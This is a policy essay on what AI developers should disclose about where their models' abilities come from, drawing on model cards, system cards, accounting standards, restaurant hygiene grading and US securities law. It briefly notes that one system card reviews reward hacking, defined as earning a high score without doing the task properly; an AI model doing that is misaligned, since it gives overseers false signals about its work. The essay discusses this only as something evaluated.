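# What AI Developers Should Disclose to the Public About Where Their Models' Capabilities Come From

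## Capability provenance and the documents that report it

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude learns skills like translation and programming through training, rather than having them written in line by line. The developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model, feeds it data, adjusts it over several rounds and then tests the result. Developers publish a good deal about the tests but little about what went into the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on their openness and found that training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. Researchers have been designing standard documents for reporting this information since 2018, and lawmakers in California and the European Union now require one. How much of this information developers should give the public is still disputed.

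*Capability provenance* is the account of which data, earlier models, training steps and tools gave a model its abilities, and which of those abilities nobody planned. It includes a record of what the developer used, how much of it, and at what stage. It also includes causal claims linking abilities to those inputs, which are much harder to establish. For example, saying that a model can write legal contracts because of a certain dataset means that it would write them worse, or not at all, if the developer had left the dataset out. A developer with a perfect record may still be unable to defend such a claim.

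Content provenance is different from capability provenance, though people confuse the two. It covers whether a picture or a paragraph is AI-made and which system made it. The usual tools are labels, file metadata and watermarks. *AI Output Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cautions that watermark detectors may give only a statistical confidence score, especially for text. Even with a flawless watermark, a viewer could learn that a machine made an image but not whose photographs the machine learned from.

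Data provenance is one part of capability provenance. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as information on how a dataset came about, including its sourcing, creation and licensing. This definition leaves out the training steps, the tools and the link between the data and any ability, so a developer might hold a valid licence for every file it used without knowing why its model plays chess well.

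(There is also "model provenance". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for establishing the identity and origin of a model, for instance whether a model circulating online is a modified copy of a known one. That gives a model's parentage, which is again only a piece of the account.)

### Where abilities come from

Most of a language model's general knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. The developer chooses and filters the sources but cannot read them all.

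Developers then fine-tune the model on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Afterward, or in alternation with fine-tuning, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Wan and colleagues observe that attention has been shifting from pretraining on internet text to reinforcement learning. If so, an account of only the web data leaves out a growing share of where a model's capabilities come from.

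Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up the other's abilities and habits. It can happen in any of the steps above. Some researchers use the word only when the developer wants the new model to mimic the old one, and call looser uses synthetic data generation. In public debate the word often covers both, as it does here. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a distilled model derives from both the teacher model and the dataset used for distillation, so anyone tracing a fault has to examine both.

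Last, a developer may connect the finished model to tools such as a web search, a command line or a second model. These tools do not change the model itself, but with a command line it may be able to do things that it could not do by writing text alone.

*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to chart these influences. It sorts the ways one dataset or model can influence another into thirteen types, and traces the ancestry of fifteen model families by hand from published technical papers. It records 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. The map for OLMo 3, which the research institute Ai2 developed and describes as fully open, has 681 items, while the map for Anthropic's Claude 4 has 56. That gap mostly reflects how much each developer disclosed, since the maps contain only what developers wrote down. The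 paper attributes the small size of the closed models' maps to missing information.

Two cases show how a developer can be wrong about its own model. The OLMo 3 team avoided building directly on Meta's Llama models because it considered the Llama licence too restrictive. But one of its fine-tuning datasets took prompts from a second collection, which took them from a third, whose prompts Llama 3.1 had rewritten. In the other case, an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up. Anthropic worked out that it had accidentally scraped Claude 3's outputs from the web and trained the new model on them.

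### The documents

The oldest of the standard documents is the datasheet, which describes a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets*, taking the idea from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet would answer questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance, including who paid for it, whether the people in it consented and can withdraw, and how much the crowdworkers earned. Gebru and colleagues wanted people to write the answers by hand, since part of the purpose was to make a dataset's creators think before they collected anything. They stated that they did not intend datasheets for tracking data provenance or as proof of what a dataset contains.

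Model cards came a few months later and describe the finished model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) addresses models that work well on average but badly for some people. For example, commercial face recognition failed on darker-skinned women, and nobody noticed until the systems were in use. The paper proposes a record of one or two pages in nine sections, centred on test results broken down by group.

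Model cards were weak on provenance from the start. The training data heading in the template carries the note "May not be possible to provide in practice" and asks for minimal information in that case. Mitchell and colleagues add that the section on how the developer built the model does not require revealing proprietary training techniques. In one of their two worked examples, for a classifier that flags toxic comments, the training data entry begins with "Proprietary", though it also mentions comments from Wikipedia and the New York Times. They also concede that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They accepted these limits deliberately, because they were designing a voluntary form that companies would agree to fill in, and test results mattered more for that purpose.

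The system card began as a description of a whole AI system. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Such a product combines several models with ordinary software, so a card for any single model gives a poor idea of what the whole does. In the accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022), Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues promised an overview of the components, how they interact and how the system uses different pieces of data. Meta hoped that both experts and ordinary users could follow it.

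The name then moved to a different kind of document. According to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*, OpenAI used it for the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed. A system card is now the long report that a large developer publishes with a new model, mainly on tests of capability and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is typical. About 40 of its 210 or so pages report capability scores, while the section on training data and process fits on one page. In that section, Anthropic lists public web information, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models", but doesn't name those models or give the share of data from any source. In a sentence or two on later training, it describes the aim (an assistant that behaves according to Anthropic's published values)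 but not which tasks the model practised. About seven pages deep in the alignment assessment do review training data, under headings such as reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly).

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had described the training data in almost the same words, despite running to more than 300 pages. *Behold Mythos!*, an outside summary of that release, listed the training data and methods as undisclosed, which is harsh but not unreasonable. Readers can study pages of results on how good the model is at finding software flaws, but they have very little information about how it got good at that.

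The newest of the four documents is the training data summary, a public description of a model's training data. It is the only one that exists because laws require it (California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act), and it doesn't cover the other sources of the model's capabilities.

### Who the public is

The designers of these forms had several readers in mind, with different stakes:

- users, who type requests into a model or rely on its answers;
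- business buyers, who build a model into a product or put it to work in a company;
- people whose writing, pictures, code or personal data went into training, mostly without their knowing;
- researchers outside the developer;
- journalists;
- bystanders, who never touch the model but live with what it does.

Both founding papers discuss bystanders. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that "impacted individuals" could use a model card to pursue remedies. Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets mainly for a dataset's creators and users, but said that affected communities and the people in the dataset might also value them.

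Anyone on the list can read a public disclosure without asking permission, but competitors and criminals can read it too. Regulators and contracted testers are not the public in this sense, because a developer can show them information in confidence. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* similarly distinguishes information that should go to everyone from sensitive information that might go only to groups that can be trusted with it, including government.

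### A test case

Suppose a developer releases a model for writing software. The developer did not deliberately include material on computer attacks in the training data, and an earlier model wrote 40% of the fine-tuning examples. Some weeks later, outsiders discover that the model can break into real computer systems.

The test case is invented but plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to do so and given network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Anthropic knew of the ability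 when it announced the model and restricted access because of it, whereas in the test case the news comes from outside, when anyone can already use the model.

The developer knew these things on the day of release:

- It had not set out to include attack material. This is a fact about its choices, and weak evidence about what the data contained.
- An earlier model had written 40% of the fine-tuning examples, and the developer knew which model.
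- The new model did well on tests of ordinary programming. The developer had run no test of attack ability.

It could have found out more:

- *Whether attack material had got in anyway.* Public code and web pages are full of bug reports, security patches and write-ups of old break-ins. Developers already run automatic classifiers over their data to clean it, and could have pointed one at this.
- *What the earlier model could do, and what had gone into it.* The developer could have tested that model and searched the examples it wrote. The ancestry is harder: as with OLMo 3, the trail may run through several other organisations, and it stops wherever one of them published nothing.
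- *Whether the new model could break into systems.* Outsiders managed to find out within weeks. A determined test before release, with the tools an attacker would use, would probably have found the same.
- *Which datasets lay behind a given answer*, if it had prepared for the question before training. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a model that learns tags for its data sources during training and can then, in a special mode, report the likely sources along with its answer. Nobody can simply switch this on afterwards.

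On that day nobody inside or outside the company knew which step had produced the ability. It might have come from the 40%, or from old security discussions in the pretraining data. It might also have been a by-product of the model getting very good at code, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The developer could check the 40% by repeating the fine-tuning without those examples and comparing the two models. That costs far less than repeating the pretraining, but the developer had no reason to try it before somebody noticed the ability. Nobody knew what else the model could do that no one had looked for.

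This sort of uncertainty can last, as it has with Mythos Preview. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks and that its skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) doubted that general progress was the main cause and suspected explicit and serious reinforcement learning instead. That suspicion may well be wrong, but outsiders have no good way to tell, because either explanation could produce a model that is good at breaking into computer systems.

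Outsiders would have similar trouble with the 40%. They can use a model's answers to guess which other model it learned from. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tests methods for doing this and finds that later fine-tuning can make an earlier source impossible to identify. If the developer in the test case did not disclose the earlier model, outsiders who found no trace of it could not conclude that the developer hadn't used it.

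## What makes a disclosure useful for a decision

Most of the true things the developer in the test case could have published on the day of release would have made no difference to anyone. A disclosure is *decision-useful* if it can change what a particular reader does and reaches that reader in time and in a usable form. Accountants have developed this idea in detail, because a company could report almost anything about itself and someone has to decide what belongs in the accounts.

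In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets the standards for companies' financial reports. Its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) lists two properties that information must have to be useful: relevance and faithful representation. Relevant information is "capable of making a difference" in a decision. It may have predictive value, meaning that readers can use it in their own forecasts, or confirmatory value, meaning that it confirms or corrects their earlier expectations. A revenue figure often has both, since an investor can use it to forecast next year's revenue and to check last year's forecast.

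Faithful representation means that the report depicts what it claims to depict, and is as complete, neutral and free from error as the company can make it. An estimate can meet this standard if the company calls it an estimate, explains its limits and makes no mistakes in the method. This matters for AI because most claims about where an ability came from can only be estimates. FASB warns that an estimate won't be particularly useful if it is uncertain enough. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules many other countries follow, is slightly more lenient. Its framework, which Australia reproduces in the AASB's *Qualitative characteristics of useful financial information*, says that even a very uncertain estimate may be useful. Under either board's framework, a developer could faithfully write "we think this ability came mostly from coding practice, but we have not tested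 that".

Information must be both relevant and faithfully represented to be useful. FASB gives the example of a company that received a building through a government grant. The company could truthfully report that the building cost nothing, but an investor would learn very little from that. The public likewise learns very little when a developer truthfully reports that it trained a model on "publicly available information."

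FASB adds four qualities that make good information more useful (comparability, verifiability, timeliness and understandability), and asks that the benefits of reporting justify the cost. But it doesn't let companies leave out a complicated matter just to make the report easier to read, since the report could then mislead. It assumes that readers know something about business and study the report diligently, and it acknowledges that even they may need an adviser.

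Accounting has a big advantage over AI documentation because its readers are clearly defined. According to the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, financial reports serve investors, lenders and other creditors, and are not directed at regulators or the public. Those readers want to know roughly the same thing, which is whether they will get their money back with a profit. A novelist and a hospital want quite different things from an AI developer, so nobody can call an AI disclosure useful without saying for whom and for which decision.

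### Whether anyone reads it

FASB asks only whether information *could* make a difference. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen American and international disclosure policies to see whether the information actually made one, and found that it was often "incomplete, incomprehensible, or irrelevant" to the people it was meant for.

When a disclosure policy works, readers change what they do in response to new information, and the company then changes its conduct to keep them as customers. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, calls this the action cycle and thinks it is likely to happen only when the information becomes part of people's everyday decisions. The cycle can fail at any step, and the project attributes failures to people's limited attention, companies that game the system, and a lack of real choice.

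Disclosure can also work in ways the cycle leaves out. A company may clean up a practice before it has to disclose it, or because it fears a lawsuit. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a handful of cases in which companies changed their systems after public audits. Still, most consumer disclosures are meant to work through the cycle, which starts only if somebody reads them.

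In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book of that name by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) blame the politics that produce the mandates, the incentives of the companies that carry them out and, above all, the limits of the people who receive the disclosures. Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, gives the example of an iTunes customer who faced 15,000 words before a 99-cent download. Shen and colleagues note that American home loans come with some fifty different disclosure forms, which have not curbed predatory lending. Even Margaret Jane Radin, whose critical reply Public Citizen posted, found it hard to disagree that people's failures to read and understand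 disclosures undermine them.

The usual answer is that consumers don't have to read a disclosure if someone else reads it for them. These intermediaries can include journalists, academics, charities, review sites and FASB's adviser. Ho argues in *Fudging the Nudge* that detailed public records of restaurant inspections let intermediaries check whether the inspections work and explain the results to diners more persuasively.

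In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp to test the effect of posting official hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. A conference version of the study reports that people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. The city already had these scores, but Yelp showed them to people who were choosing where to eat.

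This answer seems right to me in outline for AI, but it changes what one should ask for.

Consumers want a single letter or number, while intermediaries want detail in a format that lets them compare companies, and somebody has to pay for the work.

### The restaurant grades

Both sides of this dispute have cited the same example. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. From January 1998 the county gave each restaurant a card with its hygiene grade after an inspection, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants display it in the window. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but diners could now see the result as they decided whether to go in.

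Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* reported three effects of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A took in 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene before the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The hospital figure mattered most because more lenient inspectors could also have raised scores, while fewer sick people suggested that the kitchens were cleaner.

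To get that figure, Jin and Leslie compared admissions before and after the cards, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California. They also compared foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. The result became famous. Fung and colleagues treated restaurant grading as a model of good disclosure, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called it an effective "emblem of simplification". Nearly thirty jurisdictions worldwide later adopted grading.

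Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined Jin and Leslie's hospital figure, extending the admissions data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and adding decades of reported illnesses. The longer record showed a huge salmonella outbreak in southern California, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from one large ranch. It peaked around 1994 and was still receding when Los Angeles introduced the grade cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

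Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on southern California without Los Angeles. The estimated effects were about the same size, although no county there had changed its grading policy in those years. The model also wrongly assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. In the replication, fixing this cut the estimated effect of mandatory cards from about 27% to 18%. When they also used the rest of southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

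In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the policy might have spilled over to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that adding just two earlier years of data showed northern California to be a poor comparison, because it had missed the outbreak. They also found spillovers across ten counties implausible, especially because the supposed effect appeared in the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's own count, restaurants had no card to show for about 85% of that quarter.

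Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument, but they have not shown that the cards did not improve health. Their estimate is zero, with a margin of error wide enough to include a real fall of nearly a fifth. In an earlier version, they conceded that the sounder designs could miss even substantial effects.

Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on revenue and scores. Diners apparently responded to the cards, which counts against the claim that people ignore disclosures. But without the hospital figure, the rise in scores is weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, and the Transparency Policy Project itself reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The cards are one of the simplest disclosures anyone has tried, and are far easier to read than an account of an AI model's training. They probably changed what customers did, but it is unclear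 whether they made customers safer.

### How much disclosure each aim needs

Shen and colleagues apply this research to AI training data. They sort disclosures into two levels, descriptions of the data (level 1) and access to the data itself (level 2), and identify the least disclosure that would serve each aim. The table summarizes their scheme.

| Level | What the reader gets | Aims that need at least this |
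|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, sources and cleaning; whether the data include synthetic, personal or copyrighted material | Choosing a product that does not use personal data; assurance that the training data exclude test questions |
| 1b: supply chain information | How and from whom the developer got the data; consent, licences, contracts, vendors and workers' pay | Compliance with licences and terms of use; choosing products whose data workers got fair pay; checking for forced or child labour |
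| 1a and 1b together | Both descriptions | Learning whether the data contain personal information; judging data quality and the diversity of collection; judging whether to trust predictions about someone like oneself |
| 2a: membership access | A yes or no on whether a given document was in the data | Protecting copyright; finding out whether one's own name and likeness were in the data; checking for particular test questions |
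| 2b: subset access | A sample or other part of the data, or the prompts that generated it | Judging whether the data are representative, given a large enough random sample |
| 2c: full access | The whole dataset | Judging representativeness without relying on a sample |

This scheme is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and some of its entries are generous. At level 1a, for instance, the "assurance" about test questions is only the developer's word that it removed them. The scheme also covers only data, including synthetic examples and how the developer generated them, and omits the rest of the training process.

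Shen and colleagues use the scheme to identify three gaps. One is the *specification gap*, the difference between what a policy is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. Current laws mostly require descriptions, and none requires membership access, which people need to find out whether a model learned from their own work or personal data. In FASB's terms, the information the law requires isn't relevant to the decision.

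The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what companies are required to disclose and what they actually disclose. Closing it means making companies publish and checking whether what they publish is true, which is difficult from outside. Shen and colleagues want one agency in charge, with enough money and with penalties that match the violation. Otherwise, a developer may prefer to say too little and risk the smaller penalty, because a frank disclosure can give evidence to copyright owners or privacy regulators.

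The *impact gap* remains even if the information is sufficient and true. Readers may not understand it, or may have no better product to switch to. If every model that writes news articles well needs copyrighted text, a reader who objects to that has no alternative. Companies may also change what they report without changing the data they use, for example by listing thousands of sources in no useful order. Shen and colleagues recommend clear aims, a standard format and support for intermediaries, and they accept that disclosure is unsuitable for some goals.

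### Four readers

For someone choosing a chatbot to help with private letters, the facts most likely to change the choice are whether the company will train on those letters and whether the user can stop it. A plain description at level 1a is enough, provided it covers users' conversations specifically. A statement that the training data "include personal information" would not help, because any large collection of web pages contains some. A review site could list these policies for several chatbots side by side. Most other details of the model's training would probably not affect this person's choice, which will depend more on price and the quality of the chatbot's answers.

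A novelist has to decide whether to ask for a licence fee, join a lawsuit or let the matter drop. The novelist needs to know whether the training data contain their own books, which takes a membership query (level 2a), and preferably also how the developer got its copies (level 1b). Knowing only that the data contain copyrighted books doesn't help much. Neither disclosure requires the developer to publish the whole dataset, though Shen and colleagues caution that membership access is costly and may reveal something about how a developer trains its models.

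It can also be hard to answer yes or no. The data may contain a translation of the novel, or a review that quotes three paragraphs. A search for exact strings of words would miss a paraphrase. The novelist can't settle the question by getting the chatbot to reproduce a page, because models can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having trained on it. Even a "yes" will not by itself give the novelist a claim if the courts decide that training on books is fair use.

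A safety researcher has to decide which of the developer's test results to believe and what to test next. To judge the results, the researcher needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data, which again requires level 2a. A description may be enough for deciding what to test. If the developer in the test case had named the earlier model behind 40% of its fine-tuning examples on the day of release, a researcher could have checked what that model was good at and started there. The same information would have been much less useful a few weeks later, after outsiders had found the ability.

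Even full access to the data (level 2c) isn't enough for the researcher to find out whether those examples *caused* the ability, because repeating the fine-tuning without them also takes computing power and a copy of the model from before that step. The scheme also has no level for the tasks a model practised in reinforcement learning, which may be what the researcher most wants to know. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that what a model can do increasingly depends on data it generates while answering.

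The hospital is the hardest case. Suppose it must decide whether to buy a model that sorts photographs of suspicious moles, and which patients to use it for. Raman and colleagues report that models for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, are more accurate on lighter skin because lighter-skinned patients are overrepresented in the training data. So the hospital might ask whether this model's training data represent its own patients. Descriptions at levels 1a and 1b would give the hospital a rough idea, but an auditor would need a large random sample (level 2b) or the full dataset to measure this.

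Shen and colleagues object that representative data don't guarantee an unbiased model, because the developer's other training choices also affect how the model treats different groups. Representative data aren't necessary either, because a developer can make up for an imbalance by giving extra weight to examples from a small group. Raman and colleagues add that researchers still know little about how choices early in development lead to unfair results later. It's also unclear whom the data should represent when a general-purpose model may be used in a hospital, a bank or a school.

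This is a good argument against treating representative data as proof of fairness, or requiring it in the hope of making models fair, but a weaker one against disclosing what the data contain. Doctors ask about smoking even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer. If only 2% of the training photographs showed dark skin, the hospital would have a reason to test the model on darker-skinned patients before relying on it, so the figure would have predictive value in FASB's sense. The developer would also have to disclose any reweighting, because the 2% figure could be misleading without it.

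When deciding whether to buy the model, though, the hospital should give the most weight to how accurately the model diagnoses patients like its own. It should ask for results by skin type, and run the model on its own past cases if it can. The makeup of the training data matters most where those tests are weakest, for instance when the hospital has seen too few dark-skinned patients with melanoma to measure the model's accuracy on them.

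## What securities law makes companies tell investors

An investor considering shares in the company that developed the hospital's skin model mainly wants to know whether they are worth the price. American officials and judges have spent more than ninety years working out what companies must tell investors. AI developers must now follow the same rules when they sell shares to the public.

### What companies have to file

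Congress passed the two main securities laws after the crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of new shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs companies whose shares already trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both. A company selling shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which consists mostly of the prospectus that buyers receive. It then files annual reports and shorter quarterly reports. It must also report any event on a fixed list, usually within four business days, on Form 8-K. The list includes bankruptcy, a change of auditor and, since 2023, a material cyberattack on the company.

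A rulebook called Regulation S-K lists what companies must disclose. Item 103 covers lawsuits, Item 303 covers "known trends or uncertainties" that may affect results, and Item 105 covers risk factors, which are the things that make the investment "speculative or risky". Since 2020, companies have had to put risks that any company might face under a separate heading at the end of the risk factors, and to add a summary of at most two pages if the risk factors run past 15 pages. An independent auditor examines the annual accounts, but nobody audits the risk factors in the same way. The SEC doesn't vouch for them either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

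No item in Regulation S-K mentions training data or where a product's abilities came from. A developer has to report this information only if it is material.

### Material facts

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important. TSC's shareholders had voted to sell its assets to National Industries, which already held about a third of TSC's stock. One shareholder, Northway, complained that the papers sent out before the vote had understated National's control over TSC. The lower court had called a fact material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court's test is stricter than both that and FASB's "capable of making a difference". Justice Marshall feared that the lower court's test would lead nervous managers to bury shareholders in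 "an avalanche of trivial information".

This works well enough for facts, but many things investors care about have not happened yet. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer called Basic had falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who had sold after the denials for less than the eventual merger price sued. Basic argued that talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court disagreed and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A merger is about the biggest thing that can happen to a small company, so investors may want to know about a possible one long before it is likely.

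### The test case in numbers

Suppose the developer in the test case has annual revenue of $10 billion, 30% of it ($3 billion) from the coding model. Before release, its managers estimate a 5% chance that someone will find a capability serious enough to force the model off the market for a year. The expected loss is 5% of $3 billion, or $150 million, which is 1.5% of revenue.

An expected loss of 1.5% of sales may be material even though it is small. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that a misstatement below 5% is immaterial, but an SEC staff bulletin of 1999 warned them not to rely on that alone, and the *Basic* test sets no threshold. The 1.5% is also a poor guide to the effect on investors, because it averages a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing 30% of sales. Suppose the company makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and can shed only a third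 of the model's costs if it withdraws the model. A profit of $1 billion would then become a loss of $1.1 billion. A reasonable investor might well want to know about a one-in-twenty chance of that.

The source of the training data can change the expected loss. If the 40% of fine-tuning examples that an earlier model wrote were also used in the company's other products, the same finding might cost the company 80% of its revenue instead of 30%, which would raise the expected loss to 4%. So where a dataset came from could be material to investors, although no rule mentions it.

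The losses of outsiders enter differently. Suppose that in the bad case criminals use the model for break-ins that cost their victims *H* dollars, and that a share *s* of this comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines, lost customers and dearer insurance. Counting lost revenue and these payments alike as costs, the expected cost to the company is

5% × ($3 billion + *s* × *H*).

| Victims' losses (*H*) | Share that returns (*s*) | Expected cost to the company | As a share of revenue |
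|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | none | $150 million | 1.5% |
| $4 billion | a tenth | $170 million | 1.7% |
| $40 billion | none | $150 million | 1.5% |
| $40 billion | a tenth | $350 million | 3.5% |

If the company bears none of the losses from the break-ins, the break-ins can become ten times worse without changing how much investors lose. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so any harm beyond what would bankrupt the company costs them nothing more as shareholders.

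The 5% estimate is the least reliable number here because the developer had not tested for attack ability, so any figure its managers gave would have been a guess. A company that doesn't test can honestly guess low, since Item 303 covers only uncertainties that management knows about. When outsiders did find the ability, the chance of withdrawal might have jumped to 50% and the expected loss to 15% of revenue, which is clearly material. Even then, the company might not have had to file anything at once. The events that require a Form 8-K don't include discovering a dangerous ability in one's own product, and the form's cyberattack item covers attacks on the company's systems, not attacks that its product makes on others.

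### Opinions, silence and half-truths

The SEC or investors can sue a company that gets its disclosures wrong. Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets buyers sue over a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact the rules require. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For ordinary reports and public statements, investors mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, under the 1934 Act, and must show that the company lied or was reckless.

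Claims about where an ability came from will usually be opinions. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) concerned a pharmacy company that stated in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer. A developer that wrote "we believe this ability arose from general training in coding" could mislead investors in the same way if it had checked nothing, or if its own researchers had traced the ability to a set of hacking exercises.

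In reports filed after its registration statement, a company takes less legal risk by leaving a subject out than by describing it partially. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a company that stored heavy fuel oil had not discussed an international rule that was about to cut demand for it. Investors argued that Item 303 required the company to do so. The Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 over a half-truth but not over a pure omission. In the Court's example, a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake has made a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert has told a half-truth. The SEC can still act over missing items, and Section 11 still covers them in a registration statement. In the test case, a developer that didn't mention its fine-tuning data would probably be safe from investor lawsuits, but it might not be if it described the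 data as "publicly available information" when an earlier model had written 40% of the examples.

Companies have also got into trouble by warning that something might happen when it already had. In the spring of 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent, Alphabet, did not disclose this and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2021 that this could be misleading, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders might misuse its data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors' claims proceed.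 The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal and then dismissed it without a decision. That leaves the law unsettled, because the Sixth Circuit has treated risk factors as warnings about the future that imply nothing about the past.

The SEC's cases about AI have so far concerned much cruder falsehoods. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 after the SEC found that they had made false claims about using AI. In 2025, the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that the app used AI to buy goods automatically, when contract workers were buying them by hand.

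In January 2025, the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had promoted a system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that people had to step in on the great majority of orders, and that Presto had not told investors that another company owned and ran the speech recognition in its early units. The second finding is effectively about capability provenance. It mattered to investors because a company that rents its main capability is worth less than one that owns it. Presto, which was short of money, paid no fine.

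### Whether investors learn anything

The best evidence that investors value compulsory disclosure comes from 1964, when Congress extended the disclosure rules for companies listed on stock exchanges to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares these companies with similar exchange-listed companies, which the change did not affect. Between when the law was first proposed and when it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than the comparison group. They gained about another 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply.

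An earlier study by George Benston compared companies that already published their sales before 1934 with those that didn't, and found no measurable benefit from the Exchange Act. The 1964 comparison is cleaner, because the law applied to some companies and not others at the same time. Even so, Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain was new value and how much had moved from insiders to ordinary shareholders. The comparison also isn't evidence about risk factors, because Congress had imposed a package of audited accounts, rules for shareholder votes and reports of insiders' trading, and the SEC didn't require risk factors in annual reports until 2005.

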